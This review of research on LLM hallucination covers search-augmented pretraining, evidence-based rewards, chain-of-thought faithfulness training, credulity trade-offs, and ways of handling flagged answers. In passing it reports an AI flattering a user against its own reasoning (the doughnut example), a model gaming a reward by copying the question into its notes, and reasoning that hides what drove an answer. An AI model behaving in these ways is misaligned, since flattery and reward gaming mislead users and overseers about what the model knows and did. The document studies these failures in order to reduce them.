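All of these methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its facts. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) intervene during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. They insert search queries and their results into the training documents, just before facts that the results might help to predict. The model learns to write the queries and continue the document, but not to reproduce the search results. They train on real documents and use edited evidence only in the tests.

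One test uses 1,000 facts from web documents and a false alternative for each, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Albert Einstein's year of birth. The measure is

preference = log p(original value) − log p(edited value)

A positive preference is for the original value, and a negative one is for the edit. In the table, the first figure is for models with ordinary pretraining and the second is for search-trained models. Both kinds of model then had the same fine-tuning, which included many examples of searching.

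| Evidence in the input | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.30 |
| Original | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.35 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.78 |
| Edited | −1.07 / −1.46 | −0.82 / −1.47 | −0.57 / −0.93 |

With natural logarithms, a preference of −1.47 means that the edited value is about 4.3 times as likely as the original. For the ordinary model of that size, it is about 2.3 times as likely. The search-trained models respond more strongly to both kinds of evidence.

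Before fine-tuning, much of the difference between the ordinary and search-trained models came from the format. The ordinary models had never seen search results in the middle of a sentence. When Ponkshe and colleagues put the evidence at the start of the text, the ordinary models responded to it about as strongly as the search-trained ones.

After the search-heavy fine-tuning, the search-trained models also answered 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points more questions correctly when they could search the web. The most direct evidence on hallucination comes from HaluEval and RAGTruth, where the search-trained models, given the relevant evidence, more often assigned a higher probability to a supported answer than to a hallucinated one. This suggests they would hallucinate less, but the tests used ready-made answers, so they didn't count errors in answers the models wrote themselves.

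### Rewarding the effect of evidence

A reward can also come directly from comparing two runs. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) does this with models that read images. It hides part of each image, for instance 60% of its small square patches, and rewards the model when its output probabilities differ between the full and masked versions. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical.

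Suppose a photograph shows a dog with three legs. With the full image, the model gives "three" a probability of 0.9 and "four" 0.1. With the masked image, it gives "three" 0.1 and "four" 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.76. A model that answers "four" with the same probability in both runs gets no reward for using the image.

This reward isn't enough on its own, because a model could earn it by writing nonsense about masked images. The method combines it with the reward for right answers and a term that controls the randomness of the outputs. Random masking may also leave the detail that determines the answer visible, and then a good model shouldn't change its answer. The method can instead start by masking patches that contain prominent objects.

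*InfoMem* rewards text evidence in a similar way. Han and colleagues train a model that reads a long document in chunks, takes notes and answers from its final notes. A reward for right answers alone is the same for concise, relevant notes as for a jumble that happens to include the answer. They therefore add a reward based on the difference between the right answer's likelihood with the notes and its likelihood without them.

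Only attempts that end in a right answer receive this extra reward, and the method compares each attempt's gap with those of the other successful attempts at the same question. A failed attempt scores 0 and an average successful one scores 1. The score is 1.2 if the notes helped by one standard deviation more than average, and 0.8 if they helped by one standard deviation less.

The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on four tests of long documents or conversations.

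| Test | Before training | Reward for right answers only | InfoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpusQA | 14.6 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| LongMemEval | 5.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| MRCR, eight items | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| RULER | 13.3 | 34.7 | 36.8 |

The extra reward adds about two or three points on three tests, while all scores on MRCR are close to zero. These gains are small and come from a small model trained on only 512 examples. The scores measure how often the model answers correctly, not how often it invents an answer.

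Training depends heavily on the details of the reward. When Han and colleagues measured the gap for the question instead of the right answer, the model learned to copy the question into its notes. The notes then made the question easy to predict but contained little evidence, and the model's RULER score fell to 26.2. When they also applied the reward to failed attempts, accuracy collapsed midway through training.

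### Training for honest reasoning

A model's written reasoning may omit what determined its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards reasoning that would let a reader predict the model's answer to an altered question. "Faithfulness" here means that the reasoning accurately reflects what influenced the answer, not that evidence supports the answer.

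Their main version has four steps:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers.
2. Have the model reason and answer with the cue, then answer again without it.
3. Show a second model the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is right, reinforce the reasoning. If it is wrong, have the original model rewrite the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, then train towards the new version and away from the old one.

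In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, the model first argued in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Its reasoning had become more honest, but it still gave the answer the user wanted.

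On a set of logic problems, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts report a typical gain of 35 points on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. The gain was only about 2 points when a language model altered the questions in more varied ways, and some of that gain came from more consistent answers instead of better reasoning. Training also helped little with cues against an answer, raising the combined measure only from 53% to 57%.

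*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) more directly rewards the model for mentioning a factor in its explanation if changing that factor changes the model's decision, and for leaving it out otherwise.

Neither reward makes answers more accurate. Hase and Potts found that accuracy usually fell by one or two points, though they think a reward for right answers could prevent this. Honest reasoning can still limit the harm from an error, because a user who learns that an answer repeats their own opinion has reason to check it.

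### The cost in credulity

The main objection to training on edited documents is that it teaches a model to accept false documents. In the *DisentQA* example, the model has to answer "Brazil" even though the passage places Brazil next to Poland. It learns to ignore implausible details that could reveal a bad document.

Bi and colleagues' test uses documents that contradict well-known facts, so each time the model follows a document, it makes a false statement about the world. When Qwen2 7B follows 74.3% of the documents instead of 24.0%, it makes about three times as many false statements. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often documents are right when they conflict with the model's memory.

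Before training, Qwen2 followed the document 24.0% of the time and gave the remembered answer 43.3% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 74.3% and 11.6%. Their figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that these rates also hold for true documents and that the model's memory is right whenever the document is wrong.

| How often the document is right in a conflict | Right answers before training | Right answers after training |
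|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 68% |
| 50% | 34% | 43% |
| 10% | 41% | 18% |

Under these assumptions, training helps if the documents are right in more than about 39% of conflicts. A shop's own policy documents should easily meet this standard, but pages from the open web might not.

Bi and colleagues defend their method with a test on TruthfulQA, where scores on the main multiple-choice measure changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that training did not erase much of what the models had learned. But the test supplied no documents, so it can't show whether a model would use that knowledge to reject a false document.

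Ponkshe and colleagues found some loss of knowledge. When given no evidence, their search-trained models answered fewer questions correctly than the ordinary ones. This may be partly because they were trained on less ordinary text. To keep total computation equal, the 1.4-billion-parameter search-trained model was trained on 28 billion tokens of original documents, and the ordinary one on 44 billion.

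The same study included questions with false premises, which a model should challenge. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, the search-trained models handled 2.4% to 3.2% of them correctly, compared with 5.6% to 6.5% for the ordinary models. More credulous models would be expected to do worse on these questions, but the margins of error overlap and both groups did very badly. Han and colleagues also warn that their reward could amplify misleading evidence if the source documents are biased or the target answer is wrong.

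One reply is to train models to judge when to trust evidence. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps each problem the same and varies only the accompanying information across four matched conditions. It argues against training models only to resist misleading information, because a model that rejects all the information it is given can score as well as one with sound judgement unless the test also includes reliable information. *Context-DPO* has the opposite problem, since a model that follows every document would get a perfect score. A fair test needs both true and false documents, with separate scores for each, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment on decoding.

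Training a model to judge documents can help only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad. If a shop's policy has a misprinted return period, there may be nothing in the text or the model's memory to reveal the mistake.

Another reply is to have the model give two answers, one from the document and one from memory, so that users can see any conflict. Aharoni and colleagues trained a version of their model to do this. When the document was edited, the two answers matched only 18% of the time, compared with 92% for a version that had not been trained on empty and irrelevant documents. Accuracy on the edited documents was 84.9%, almost the same as for the version that gave one answer.

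However, the second answer may not be independent of the document. When asked who "the guy" on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* is, the model gave Scott Disick as its answer from memory with the original passage and Kanye West with the edited one. Both men appeared on the show, but an answer that came only from memory should not have changed with the document.

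## What can be done with an answer that fails the test?

Even a model trained on altered evidence will sometimes hallucinate, so a system that tests its answers needs a plan for the ones that fail. The test doesn't supply the right answer. Suppose a shop's policy allows returns within 30 days, its chatbot answers "You have 60 days", and a detector flags the sentence. The table shows the main options.

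| Option | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Hedge the claim | "You probably have about 60 days." |
| Rewrite it from the document | "You have 30 days." |
| Regenerate the answer | A new answer, which may be right or wrong |
| Abstain | "I can't confirm the return period." |
| Repair the retrieval | A new answer based on a better search |
| Send it to a stronger checker or a person | A checked answer, after a delay |

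A failed test doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out that withdrawing one piece of evidence can leave other support for an answer intact. A fair evaluation of any way of handling failed answers therefore counts both the errors it corrects and the good answers it spoils.

### Rewriting the claim

Feng's method rewrites each flagged statement according to its type of error:

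- **Factual:** add a qualifier such as "likely" or "reportedly".
- **Temporal:** replace an exact date with an approximate one, such as "around 1945".
- **Quantitative:** replace an exact number with a range or an approximation.
- **Logical:** turn a claim about causes into one about correlation.

Feng reports that this reduces hallucination scores by an average of 24.5%, but the average score fell from 0.734 to 0.489, which is 0.245 points, or one third. The score is the detector's own estimate of how likely a statement is to be a hallucination. It can fall just because the new wording changes the model's confidence, so the drop doesn't show that more statements became true. Feng also reports success in 78.5% of detected cases without defining success.

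Hedging alone can't correct a false claim. The temporal rule should turn "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" into "The Berlin Wall fell around 1988", which is still misleading. Feng's rewritten version instead has "around late 1989". Other rewrites correct the length of the Nile and change the number of human genes from 30,000 to between 20,000 and 25,000. These improvements come from new facts, not from the hedging rules, and a system that can look up the correct facts has little need to hedge false claims. Feng attributes the Nile figure to "external validation", although the method is supposed to need no external resources.

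Hedging also makes true statements worse when the detector wrongly flags them. For example, "The human heart has approximately four chambers" is less accurate than "The human heart has four chambers." A better evaluation would have people count the true statements before and after rewriting, as well as how many true ones became needlessly vague.

### Regenerating the answer

Asking a model to reconsider its answer rarely helps unless it also receives new information. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed at least as many correct answers to wrong ones as the reverse.

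*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) separated the effect of new evidence from that of a second chance to answer. Qwen3-32B answered questions about small tables, each with one missing value that the model could look up. A program tried every possible value in the gap. It flagged an answer as unsupported if the right answer depended on the missing value and the model had given an answer without looking it up. The program flagged 33 of 512 responses.

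Bronder then resumed each of the 33 conversations from the same point with three versions of the look-up result, which differed by only one character. The model withdrew its answer all 33 times when the result undermined it, and kept its answer all 33 times when the result supported it or contained no information.

In a separate experiment with 64 questions, the program flagged 21 answers, 11 of which were right by luck. Looking up the missing values corrected the other 10 and made none of the right answers wrong. However, the tasks were artificial, and the evidence always settled the question. A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the value every time, so it made no errors of this kind.

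New context can also make a model abandon a good answer, though it can improve a poor one. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model hypothetical variations on a case and have it reconsider its original answer. In one example, a patient had severe acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, and the model put the chance of death at 85%. The model lowered this to 14% after it was prompted to consider that the cause might be reversible, and the patient survived.

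But a changed answer doesn't show that the original was wrong. The overall effect is

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and regeneration corrects 12 and spoils 8, accuracy rises only to 74%. Han and colleagues therefore train the component that writes the variations to correct wrong answers and preserve right ones, instead of rewarding every change. In principle, a system should use the new context only if

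chance of correcting × benefit of a correction > chance of spoiling × cost of a spoiled answer

Suppose regenerating an answer has a 10% chance of correcting it and a 4% chance of spoiling it. Regeneration is worthwhile if both outcomes matter equally. If a spoiled answer does three times as much harm as a correction does good, the expected harm (0.12) exceeds the expected benefit (0.10), and the system should keep the original answer.

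### Counterfactual debate

A model may also keep returning to the answer it already prefers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, made the model argue for other answers before choosing one. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect candidate answers, either from the options in the question or by sampling the model several times.
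2. Tell the model that one candidate is correct and have it explain why. Repeat this for each candidate.
3. Have another copy of the model attack each explanation, and have the first copy defend it.
4. Give all the debates to a third copy, which chooses an answer.

A false answer should be harder to defend because any argument for it must include false claims or bad reasoning. In a test with true-or-false claims, models defending the false side gave in only about 10 percentage points more often than models defending the true side.

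The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column is the average number of tokens per question on CommonsenseQA.

| Method | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with written reasoning | 78.3% | 74.7% | 103 |
| Majority vote over seven answers | 80.7% | 77.3% | 723 |
| Arguments for each candidate, no debate | 76.3% | 75.0% | – |
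| Counterfactual debate | 82.7% | 79.3% | 2,468 |

Debate answered only six more questions correctly than voting in each set of 300, and it used more than three times as many tokens. The debate step seems to matter, since accuracy was lower when the judge saw only the initial arguments. However, adding further rounds of debate or more wrong candidates reduced accuracy.

Later research makes debate look less promising. In ordinary debate, copies of a model read each other's answers, but *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains to majority voting. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%.

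Pavlíček and colleagues compared voting with a more structured procedure on 300 real-world claims, using the same evidence for both. In the structured procedure, two models propose quotations for and against a claim, a third judges what each quotation establishes, and a program derives a verdict or abstains. A single model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, and a vote over five of its verdicts got 196 right. The structured procedure alone got 153 to 164 right, because it abstained on almost half of the claims. Using its verdict where it reached one and the single model's verdict otherwise got 195 right, about the same as voting with a similar amount of computation.

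### Declining to answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation*, used counterfactual prompts to decide when a RAG system should abstain. The model answers from the retrieved passages, then answers twice more, once after a prompt that challenges the quality of the passages and once after a prompt that challenges how it used them. The system keeps the original answer if neither prompt changes it and discards it if both do. If only one does, the model decides whether to keep it.

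On 7,785 TriviaQA questions, 28.7% of ChatGPT's original answers were wrong, compared with 14.9% of the answers the system kept. But the system discarded a third of all answers, and the published figures imply that about 44% of those were right.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) tests a system that abstains when neither the model's memory nor the documents seem reliable. The paper gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On that scale, Chen and colleagues' method would raise ChatGPT's average score only from 0.43 to 0.47. If a wrong answer scored −3 instead, the average would rise from −0.15 to 0.27.

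Abstaining whenever the document contradicts the model's memory can do much more harm. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the passages were insufficient. The models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage supported a false answer.

Setiawan then had the models answer again without the passages. If a model was at least 50% confident in this second answer and it differed from the first, the system abstained. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the system also refused 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly with good passages. A likely reason is that the models often remembered wrong answers, so the system abstained even when the passage was good. Without passages, they correctly answered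 only 12% of the questions in the misleading test. The check also treated some answers as contradictory when they differed only in wording. Setiawan presents it as a diagnostic baseline, not as something to deploy.

Abstention is more useful when it identifies what is missing, because the user then knows what to look for. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about where a museum's founder was born. After the researchers delete the passage with her birthplace, their system answers that the evidence identifies the founder but doesn't give her birthplace.

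### Repairing the retrieval

If the search missed the relevant text, the system needs to find it before the model can give a supported answer. Kim and colleagues tried three repairs on the 1,925 faults that their altered documents and search settings had exposed:

- **More passages:** The system normally fetched one passage per question. Fetching three repaired 32.5% of the faults introduced before retrieval, and so did fetching five.
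- **A stronger generator:** Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4 repaired 32.6% of the faults introduced after retrieval.
- **Reranking:** A language model scored pieces of text for relevance, and the system answered from the best six at most. This repaired 30.8% of the faults introduced before retrieval and 23.2% of those introduced after it.

At least one repair worked for 830 faults, or 43.1%. This is a best case, because a real system would have to choose the right repair for each fault. Kim and colleagues don't report how many faults would have disappeared if they had rerun the system, or how many good answers the repairs would spoil.

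The repairs fixed 55% of the faults on the four financial datasets but only 10.2% on RepLiQA, the set of fictional documents. This suggests that the faults have different causes. Financial questions often require several figures from a long report, so a single passage can easily omit part of the evidence. Each RepLiQA question concerns one short document, and the search probably already finds the right text. Most of the remaining RepLiQA faults probably come from how the model handles the altered text. GPT-5.4 repaired only 7.8% of the RepLiQA faults introduced after retrieval, so a stronger model isn't enough to correct them.

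Whether fetching more text helps also depends on the type of alteration. Fetching five passages repaired 49.1% of the faults caused by changing the model that matches questions to text, but only 16.4% of those caused by planted contradictions. More text doesn't necessarily show which of two contradictory statements is true. In one case, GPT-5.4 still repeated a planted claim that an app couldn't convert currencies. If a shop's documents give return periods of both 30 and 45 days, someone at the shop has to correct them.

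### Sending the answer to a checker or a person

Most sentences from a good chatbot are supported, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are unsupported. The detector catches 80% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 16% of the supported ones, roughly the rates implied by Feng's results on TruthfulQA. It would then flag 40 unsupported sentences and 152 supported ones.

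| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 152 | 798 | 950 |
| **Total** | **192** | **808** | **1,000** |

Of the 192 flags, 152 (79%) are false. In Feng's test, only about 17% were false, because half of the test items were hallucinations. The detector is no worse here, but it has far more sound sentences to flag by mistake.

If the system silently deleted every flagged sentence, the share of unsupported sentences would fall from 5% to 1.2%, but the system would delete nearly four supported sentences for every unsupported one. Some of those deletions could make an answer misleading. If the chatbot writes "You have 30 days to return goods. Sale items are not returnable", deleting the second sentence could lead a customer to buy a sale item expecting to return it. The customer could not tell that a warning was missing.

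Bouke therefore recommends showing flagged sentences to a person, along with the passage that might support each one, instead of having the detector filter them out without review. At one minute per sentence, checking the 192 flagged sentences would take about 3 hours, compared with almost 17 for all 1,000. Bouke also advises setting the cut-off according to how much work review takes and the share of unsupported sentences expected in real use.

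A stronger checker can reduce the reviewer's work, but a larger model isn't always a better checker. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters judged 156 claims correctly, 30 fewer than the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model much more often gave no verdict, and the verdicts it did give were no more accurate.

Suppose a second checker confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. It would send the reviewer 36 unsupported sentences and about 8 supported ones, or 44 sentences to read instead of 192. But 14 unsupported sentences would go unreviewed instead of 10.
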